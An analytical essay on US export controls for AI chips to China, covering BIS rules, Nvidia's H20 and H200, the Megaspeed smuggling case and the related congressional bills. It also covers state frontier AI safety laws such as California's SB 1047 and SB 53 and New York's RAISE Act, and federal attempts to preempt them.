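A company that wants to export a listed chip to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office. The outcome depends largely on whether BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to agree, or under "case-by-case review", which means they weigh each sale. BIS also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American software or machinery, because factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's best chips and the chips could otherwise go straight from there to China.

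BIS classes chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

Chip designers can avoid any threshold by staying just below it. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia left its processors unchanged, slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these modified chips.

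BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and adding one for performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a 2,400 limit for chips of its density. TPP doesn't account for memory, and the H20's memory is fast, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users' questions. The chip was therefore more useful than its TPP alone would indicate.

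Chips are still much easier to control than software. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it in minutes and send it anywhere, and nobody can take it back. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and a company that wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them, a large building and a lot of electricity. Chips also go out of date, so a country that loses its supply falls further behind each year. The weak point is renting, because export rules generally do not stop a Chinese company from using chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, since no chip enters China.

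### From the first rule to the H200

| Date | What the government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's Commerce Department issued the first controls on AI chips and the machines that make them | Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS changed the thresholds | Sales of the slowed-down versions ended |
| January 2025 | Biden's officials issued the "AI diffusion" rule | Most other countries would have had limits too |
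| April 2025 | Trump's Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| May 2025 | It abandoned the diffusion rule | Limits on China stayed; the new limits elsewhere never took effect |
| July and August 2025 | It agreed to license the H20, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue | H20 sales became legal again |
| December 2025 | Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25% going to the government | A far stronger chip than the H20 became available |
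| January 2026 | BIS put this into a rule | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |

Biden's officials wrote the diffusion rule because limits on China alone had moved the trade to other countries. The rule would have let eighteen close allies buy freely, barred sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and set quotas for everyone else, including India, Israel and Singapore. Nvidia and several governments that had not expected quotas objected strongly. Trump's officials dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, arguing that its paperwork would stifle American innovation and that it would insult friendly countries.

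The January 2026 rule still applies. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case if the exporter meets certain security requirements, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule sets a ceiling of 21,000 on a chip's total processing performance, which includes the H200 but excludes Blackwell, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker sells to American customers.

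The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and federal law restricts fees for export licences, a problem the Congressional Research Service (2026) examined in March. So Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of these chips when the buyer is outside the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes. A chip made in Taiwan goes to the United States for testing, incurs the tariff on arrival and then continues to China.

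Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. This justification worried hawks more than the chip itself did. It is an unusual reason to loosen a security control, because a 25% charge does not make a chip less dangerous in the hands of a rival's army.

### Why hawks and longtermists agree

Hawks point out that the same chip can train a chatbot or help an army find targets. An American exporter that sells chips to a Chinese company cannot be sure that the Chinese military will never use them. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Hawks therefore put little trust in promises about who will use the chips, and believe that only a limit on how many reach China will keep its forces behind.

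Longtermists worry about the race to build advanced AI. A laboratory with a competitor a month behind it has little time to test a model before release, and every additional country that can build frontier models adds to the pressure. Export controls might also help longtermists secure a future agreement between the United States and China to limit advanced AI. Inspectors would need something to count, and chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium in nuclear agreements. A country that controls the chip supply could offer access to it in exchange for the other country's agreement.

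There is also a longtermist case against the controls. If Chinese leaders believe that America is trying to hold China back permanently, they have less reason to trust an American proposal for mutual restraint and more reason to build their own chip factories, which American officials could not shut down. As those factories improve, the controls give America less leverage.

In Washington the longtermists have mostly used the hawks' arguments. Before a committee vote in January 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave Republican members a fact sheet on the bill. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), ARI cited Chinese admissions that the country could not beat America in AI without better chips, and said the bill would speed up exports to allies. In Axios' account, ARI did not argue for slowing AI down. This is sensible lobbying,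 but it is unclear how many of those Republicans would support the longtermists' other aims.

### The argument that sales keep China dependent

Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until 2026, argue that refusing to sell AI chips to China helps it in the long run. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia chips using Nvidia's software. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to learn Huawei's system instead. Huawei then gets the revenue and experience, improves its chips and starts to compete with Nvidia in other countries. They argue that if the United States keeps selling chips a generation behind its best, Chinese companies will continue to build on American technology, and American companies can spend the profits on staying ahead.

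The argument assumes that Beijing will let its companies stay dependent. China set up its first national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When the H200 rule came out, Bloomberg noted that Sacks himself had said China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese companies still wanted the chip, with more than two million H200s on order by February, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026).

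Beijing's reluctance partly supports Nvidia's argument, because Chinese officials would probably not discourage their companies from buying H200s unless they thought the imports would hurt Huawei. But Beijing can admit only the chips its developers badly need and reserve the rest of the market for its own manufacturers, so the United States is unlikely to get the benefit that Sacks promised from Chinese dependence.

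### What the evidence shows about computing power and smuggling

China makes few AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council and supports strict controls, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's 2025 output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that the share would fall over the next two years. Two million H200s would be ten times the number of chips Kessler said Huawei could make. On these numbers, American sales could add far more to China's computing power than its own factories do, and Huawei could not replace Nvidia worldwide.

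Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, which has received longtermist money, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Prosecutors have since brought larger cases. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a grand jury indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The charge has not yet been tested in court.

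The evidence favours the hawks on the main factual question, which is whether the controls restrict China's computing power. Opponents cite smuggling as proof that the controls fail, but a busy black market also suggests that China is short of chips, since people do not pay smugglers for goods they can easily get at home. It is less clear what the restriction achieves, because DeepSeek built strong models with fewer and weaker chips than its American competitors had, and nobody outside China knows how much computing its army needs.

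### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, the first of three bills to tighten the controls, would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling to China or other countries under arms embargoes. It would also have barred them from offering buyers abroad better prices. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren filed it in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

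Banks and Warren, the bill's sponsors, pitched it to different audiences. Banks went on Steve Bannon's podcast and called it "simply an American first amendment". Warren, quoted in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), said it would stop small businesses and start-ups from having to wait behind China's technology giants. ARI supported the bill. Microsoft and Amazon, which Warren usually criticises, also supported it because it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips.

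Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, opposed the GAIN AI Act. Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* makes the best case against it, arguing that American buyers faced no shortage. It quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. It also warns that the paperwork would delay deliveries to all buyers, including Americans.

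If there really was no shortage, though, Nvidia would have had no backlog to clear, and the central requirement would have had little effect on it. The remaining objections are the paperwork, which is a real but modest concern, and the precedent, since a Congress that had decided which customers Nvidia must serve first might later bar it from serving some customers at all.

The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 in a package of amendments its leaders considered uncontroversial. The House version of the defence bill did not include it, so a few leaders had to decide in private whether to keep it. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and members of Congress in Washington. The negotiators left the measure out. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report published in Transport Topics, described a lobbying fight that had set "China hawks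 and AI safety advocates" against Nvidia and other companies. It counted the outcome as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. On 8 December, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

Nvidia's lobbying probably made the difference, although the White House had also lobbied against the measure. Republican leaders had little reason to defy their own president over an amendment that the House had never adopted.

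### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that same month, modelling it on the rules for foreign arms sales. The bill set two performance thresholds. Exporters would need a licence to sell chips above the lower threshold, and Congress could block it by joint resolution. Nobody could sell chips above the higher threshold to a "country of concern". As part of a deal with Democrats, Mast's committee added a ban of at least two years on selling Blackwell chips to China.

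Sacks publicly agreed with a post that said the bill would handicap Trump and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating it. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, also attacked the bill. Mast replied to Sacks on X, "You can advise him to sell H200 chips to China if you want", and added that he would advise the opposite. Two of Mast's Republican colleagues, Bill Huizenga and Warren Davidson, alleged that corporate lobbyists or paid influencers were behind the online campaign. Neither Axios nor Roll Call reported proof of this.

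On 21 January 2026 the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Members still disagreed about the H200. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to ban that chip too and had his own bill to do it. Republicans voted down a Democratic amendment that only called H200 sales a danger to national security. Mast had advised on X against those sales, but he opposed the amendment, saying it would disregard the national security conditions placed on them.

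The power to block licences is also weaker than it looks, because the president can veto a joint resolution just like a bill. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one over a president's veto. That power has mattered mainly because officials who know that Congress will see a sale in advance tend to consult members first. The ban on Blackwell is much stronger, since it applies without any further vote.

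### The Chip Security Act

Neither of those bills would do much about smuggling. In May 2025, Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. It would make chipmakers help verify that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads the Senate version. The hawkish lobbying group FDD Action (2026) urged members to vote for the bill.

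The bill allows several methods, including inspections of data centres, statements by the owners and signals from the chips. In the signal method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. A slow reply is inconclusive because an ordinary network delay could also cause it, but a chip registered in Singapore that never replied quickly to a server there would be worth inspecting.

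In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster is not a neutral source, because he wants the bill to pass, but he could hardly expect such a specific claim to go unchallenged if it were false.

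Mast's committee approved the bill on 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reports a voice vote. Either way, hardly anyone openly opposed the bill.

Some people in the longtermist community think the Chip Security Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text provides for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the inspection date can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. Both points are fair, and the delay matters more to someone who expects transformative AI within a few years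 than to a hawk who expects to compete with China for decades.

### The 2026 defence bill

By July 2026, Banks and Warren had got the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts into the main package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. A news item reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) called this "a big win for China hawks". The package also contained the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. It did not include the GAIN AI Act, and the Blackwell ban had been shortened from two years to 18 months.

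The opponents then asked Congress to keep the defence bill free of such additions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in November that this would protect American technology by avoiding harm to the chip industry. These appeals had little effect. On 3 December, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to agree to include the three bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

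House Republicans released the final text of the defense bill on 8 December. McGuire told Reuters that it would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require Commerce Department licences for remote access to AI chips, which would close the renting gap. H200 sales would still be allowed case by case. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days, so none of this was yet law.

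Hawks were mainly responsible for advancing the bills. They chaired the committees and sponsored the legislation, and the committee votes were so one-sided that the bills would very likely have passed committee without ARI's fact sheets. Longtermists can claim more credit for the original idea. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET, whose funding came almost entirely from longtermists, had argued for chip controls before Biden's officials adopted the idea, and some of those researchers then joined his administration.

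### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Reuters credits part of the bills' momentum to a scandal that broke in the autumn of 2026 over Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore that bought a very large number of Nvidia's chips. Investigators suspect that it passed some of them to China, which would have broken the export rules.

Even the amount it bought is unsettled. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 11 November, Warren and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, put its purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024. Three weeks later, Warren and Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote in another letter that it had bought nearly $12 billion worth between March 2024 and June 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, the higher figure would buy about 400,000 chips, twice what Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. No public evidence shows how many of the chips it bought reached China.

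Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that, after 11 hours of questions in Congress, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. Huang has also acknowledged a close personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The press accounts describe Huang as the target of a spying operation, and he told Congress that he had shared nothing sensitive.

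The government's conduct is harder to judge. Commerce Department investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted those investigators in August 2025 and said that Kessler had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department, which had asked for it. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, there were no public charges and the Justice Department had not confirmed that it was investigating. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which should show what the company had been told and when. Until they are released, the claim that Nvidia got an investigation shut down remains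 an allegation. The transfer has a plausible innocent explanation, since export cases often move to prosecutors once they look criminal.

Warren and Wyden also question how Nvidia reports its sales. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they note that in the year to January 2025 the company attributed over $23 billion of revenue, 18% of its total, to customers with billing addresses in Singapore. Nvidia then switched to listing revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared in the table. The company says the new method gives a better picture. It had already disclosed that the goods billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere", which would be consistent with either ordinary central billing or smuggling.

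Biden's diffusion rule was meant to close this kind of route, but Megaspeed made most of its purchases before companies would have had to comply. Checks on where chips go after a sale, which the Chip Security Act would require, would have been more useful.

### How progressives joined in

The affair made allies of people who rarely agree. On 3 December 2026, exactly a year after his lobbying visit to the Capitol, Huang testified at a televised hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said. Warren, speaking next, said that Huang had put national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let it happen. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

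Warren already held this position before the scandal. She had sponsored the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, and in September 2026 she, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim of New Jersey had pressed Trump over chip controls while he met China's president, Xi Jinping, as reported in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The three bills were also already in the defence package in July. The scandal's main effect was to make opposing them embarrassing, because a senator who wanted to remove them in December would have had to explain why he was doing Nvidia a favour.

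For progressives the case is about corporate power as much as China. They see in it a pattern they also see in other industries, in which a very rich company allegedly broke the rules, its executives had easy access to officials, and the officials were slow to act. Other groups on the left have made the same argument, and the consumer group Public Citizen has published a timeline, *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. In the hearing Warren also called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence". Scott, who wants America to win the AI race, did not. Warren is due to chair the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027.

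### Where the alliance could break

A treaty with China would divide the allies most sharply. Longtermists value the controls partly as something to trade away, so if China accepted inspections and a limit on the most dangerous AI, many would want the US to sell it chips in return. Hawks who see China as a permanent military rival would regard that as giving up the advantage they had fought for. The minority of hawks who fear superintelligence itself might side with the longtermists.

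The defence bill already creates some tension over this. A statutory ban would stop Trump from trading Blackwell chips to Xi for soybean purchases, which pleases everyone in the alliance, but it would also stop a president from trading them for an AI safety agreement. If Trump signs the bill in December, the ban will expire in mid-2028, and its supporters will then have to decide whether to renew it or bargain with it. The tracking requirement is less divisive because a government could use much of the same equipment to locate smuggled chips and to check that both sides were keeping a treaty.

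The allies also disagree about what America should do with its lead. Hawks mostly want American companies to use the time to get further ahead, while longtermists want them to use it to slow down and test. They can leave this disagreement unsettled as long as the debate is about Chinese customers. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department raised the issue for an American company when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its best models.

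A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would split the coalitions differently. It would deny advanced chips to any country without rules against existential risks from AI. Under a strict reading, that could include close allies. Hawks want those allies to buy American chips instead of Chinese ones, so they would be on the same side as Nvidia on this question.

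## State safety laws and the attempts to override them

States have passed far more AI law than Congress has. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Many of these laws concern particular uses of AI, such as chatbots or faked images. California, New York and Illinois went further by passing laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, laws that longtermists had failed to get from Congress. Since May 2025, AI companies and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override state laws. Congress has so far refused to do so because of opposition from groups that agree on little else.

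### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year. If a violation led to serious harm, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing, or 30% for a repeat violation.

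The bill's outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth organisation Encode and the California arm of the progressive Economic Security Project. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

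Democrats in Sacramento and Washington disagreed about the bill. Wiener's colleagues in the legislature passed it by large majorities, but eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Lofgren complained that it addressed hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones, repeating the distraction charge of 2023, and that it would discourage companies from publishing their models for anyone to use. Her district and Khanna's are in Silicon Valley, so they had local employers to consider. But her concern about open models was serious. Although Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, a developer could still have been sued over what others did with a model it had released.

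Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work but not a smaller one making critical decisions in a power grid. This is a good argument about present harms but a weaker one about catastrophe, because the models most able to help somebody build a weapon have usually been the most expensive, though the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

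### What the later laws require

Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend something better. They favoured transparency, and Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, around their advice. He dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the compulsory audits from his earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Andreessen Horowitz and several business groups opposed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

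In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The bill included fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
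| **Developers covered** | Those whose models cost over $100 million and used over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| **Main duties** | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register with the state |
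| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Highest fine** | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats, where serious harm results | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Illinois then revived part of SB 1047 in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act take effect at the start of 2027. New York has already opened its register of developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

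None of these laws requires a company to obtain permission before releasing a model. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode and is one of the laws' main promoters, admitted to Qureshi in a May 2026 podcast interview that their direct effect is modest, since many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She values the laws mainly because they give a few well-resourced states the officials and powers to act quickly if Congress does nothing.

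### Encode's alliance

Revanur founded Encode at 15 as a network of student volunteers. Their enthusiasm was hard to turn into laws, so she began to recruit groups that already had something to lose from AI. These include mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Hollywood actors and Nashville singers who fear that software will copy their voices, and conservatives who put the family first. Encode brought them together with AI safety researchers. SAG-AFTRA's members, for example, could support SB 1047 without having an opinion about superintelligence, because they wanted the state to be able to regulate AI companies. The actors' contracts and faces gave them standing with legislators that safety researchers lacked.

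An alliance like this may weaken its demands until every member can accept them. Revanur says Encode has "very clear internal bright lines" to prevent that. Governors and companies seem to have done most of the weakening, since Encode had sponsored the duties that disappeared between SB 1047 and SB 53.

She also argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. The veto did lead to the expert report, and SB 53 looked moderate beside SB 1047. But Wiener might have passed a transparency law in 2024 if he had proposed one.

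The alliance became important enough to draw its opponents' attention. In 2025, after Encode filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. News of the subpoena spread widely online and brought Encode more publicity than any of its bills.

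### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt at preemption offered the states very little. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

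The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority, so Republicans needed no Democratic votes. But budget rules exclude provisions with no real effect on federal money. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, which meant a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money.

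Since Democrats could not stop the bill alone, the outcome depended on Republicans. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the opposition grew. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI. Her legislature normally meets every other year, so it could not have responded to the provision until 2027.

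Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from voice cloning. He offered to halve the ban to five years and to exempt some laws, including ones on child safety and performers' voices. Blackburn accepted, then withdrew after Steve Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. At about one in the morning, according to Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, everyone realised that the ban did not have enough votes. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, moved to strike it out. The Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the ban.

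The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was lost, and senators rarely want to be on record supporting a losing cause. Leicht also suggests in *The Devil You Know* that technology investors allied with Trump had never fought hard for the ban, because they prefer to avoid arguments that ordinary voters notice. Blackburn's decision is more telling than the margin, since she gave up a deal containing most of what her state's musicians had asked for. Progressives and safety groups had helped make the ban notorious, but pressure from the populist right ended the last compromise.

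### The first defence bill

Republican leaders revived preemption within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were circulating language to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, StateScoop reported. This route was harder than the budget bill because Senate Democrats could filibuster the defence bill.

The supporters' proposal was also unclear. Two days before leaders were expected to release the bill, Adams (2025) noted in the conservative Daily Signal that nobody outside the talks knew its exact wording, and that it might void many state laws protecting children. Meanwhile, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, ran advertisements calling for federal standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property, though the negotiators had not published a standard.

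Opponents on the right fought the measure, as they had in the summer. Huckabee Sanders again came out against it, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida joined her, and more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to object, according to The Washington Stand, the Family Research Council's news site. Democrats had their own reasons to oppose it. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that their candidates had just done well in elections in which several of them campaigned for AI companies to pay more for electricity. He cited a poll in which only 17% of Americans wanted to see greater use of AI in everyday life.

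On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added, according to the trade news site PYMNTS, that preemption was the kind of measure "you have to build a separate coalition on". His party had twice tried to avoid building one by attaching preemption to other legislation.

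Several senior Democrats opposed this override but still wanted federal rules. They told Courier Newsroom, a left-leaning outlet, that they would make a national AI standard a first-year priority if their party won the House.

### Trump's executive order

Trump responded by acting without Congress. In a post quoted by StateScoop, he announced a "ONE RULE" order and warned that requiring AI to meet the rules and approvals of 50 states would destroy it "in its infancy". He signed the order on 11 December 2025.

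The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most "onerous" laws and deny the states that had them any money left over from a federal broadband programme after the cost of building networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices would override state laws.

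In return, Trump promised that the statute his advisers drafted would not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or states' own purchases of AI. The first two exemptions were plainly meant for the populist right. Frontier safety laws got no exemption, and a federal disclosure standard would have competed directly with SB 53. The order singled out only one law for criticism, a Colorado act of 2024 against algorithmic discrimination. Progressives had championed it, but those on the right who had opposed the moratorium had little reason to defend it, so the order was a better attempt at dividing the opposition than Cruz's had been.

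California stood to lose the most, since it had passed more AI regulation since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The order's legal basis is weak. A federal agency can override a state law only with authority from Congress, which has given the communications commission no clear authority over AI models. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling also weakens the order's claim that state laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The task force would have a better chance arguing that state laws violate free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content, and an AI company could argue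 that a compulsory safety report is similar. But a report on bioweapon risk is less a matter of opinion than one on hate speech, so courts could well treat the two differently.

### Colorado gives way

The order had an effect before any judge ruled on it. Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The replacement mainly requires a company to tell people when it uses AI to make decisions about them. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

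Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, local businesses had lobbied against it for two years, and the legislature had already postponed it once. But a lawsuit is more likely to make a state back down when the state already doubts its own law. Progressives lost the country's broadest law on AI discrimination this way, while the frontier safety laws that longtermists cared about survived intact.

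On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its statement. The agency proposed that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The theory is that a state makes a company deceive its customers if it requires the company to adjust a model's accurate answers to avoid unequal results. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By late November no court had ruled on the question.

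### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the administration published the recommendations Trump had ordered. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws on AI development, and offered more in exchange than either earlier attempt had. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists privacy protections for children, age checks, and tools for parents. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) also lists protections for communities and free speech and help for workers, but notes that the administration warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability.

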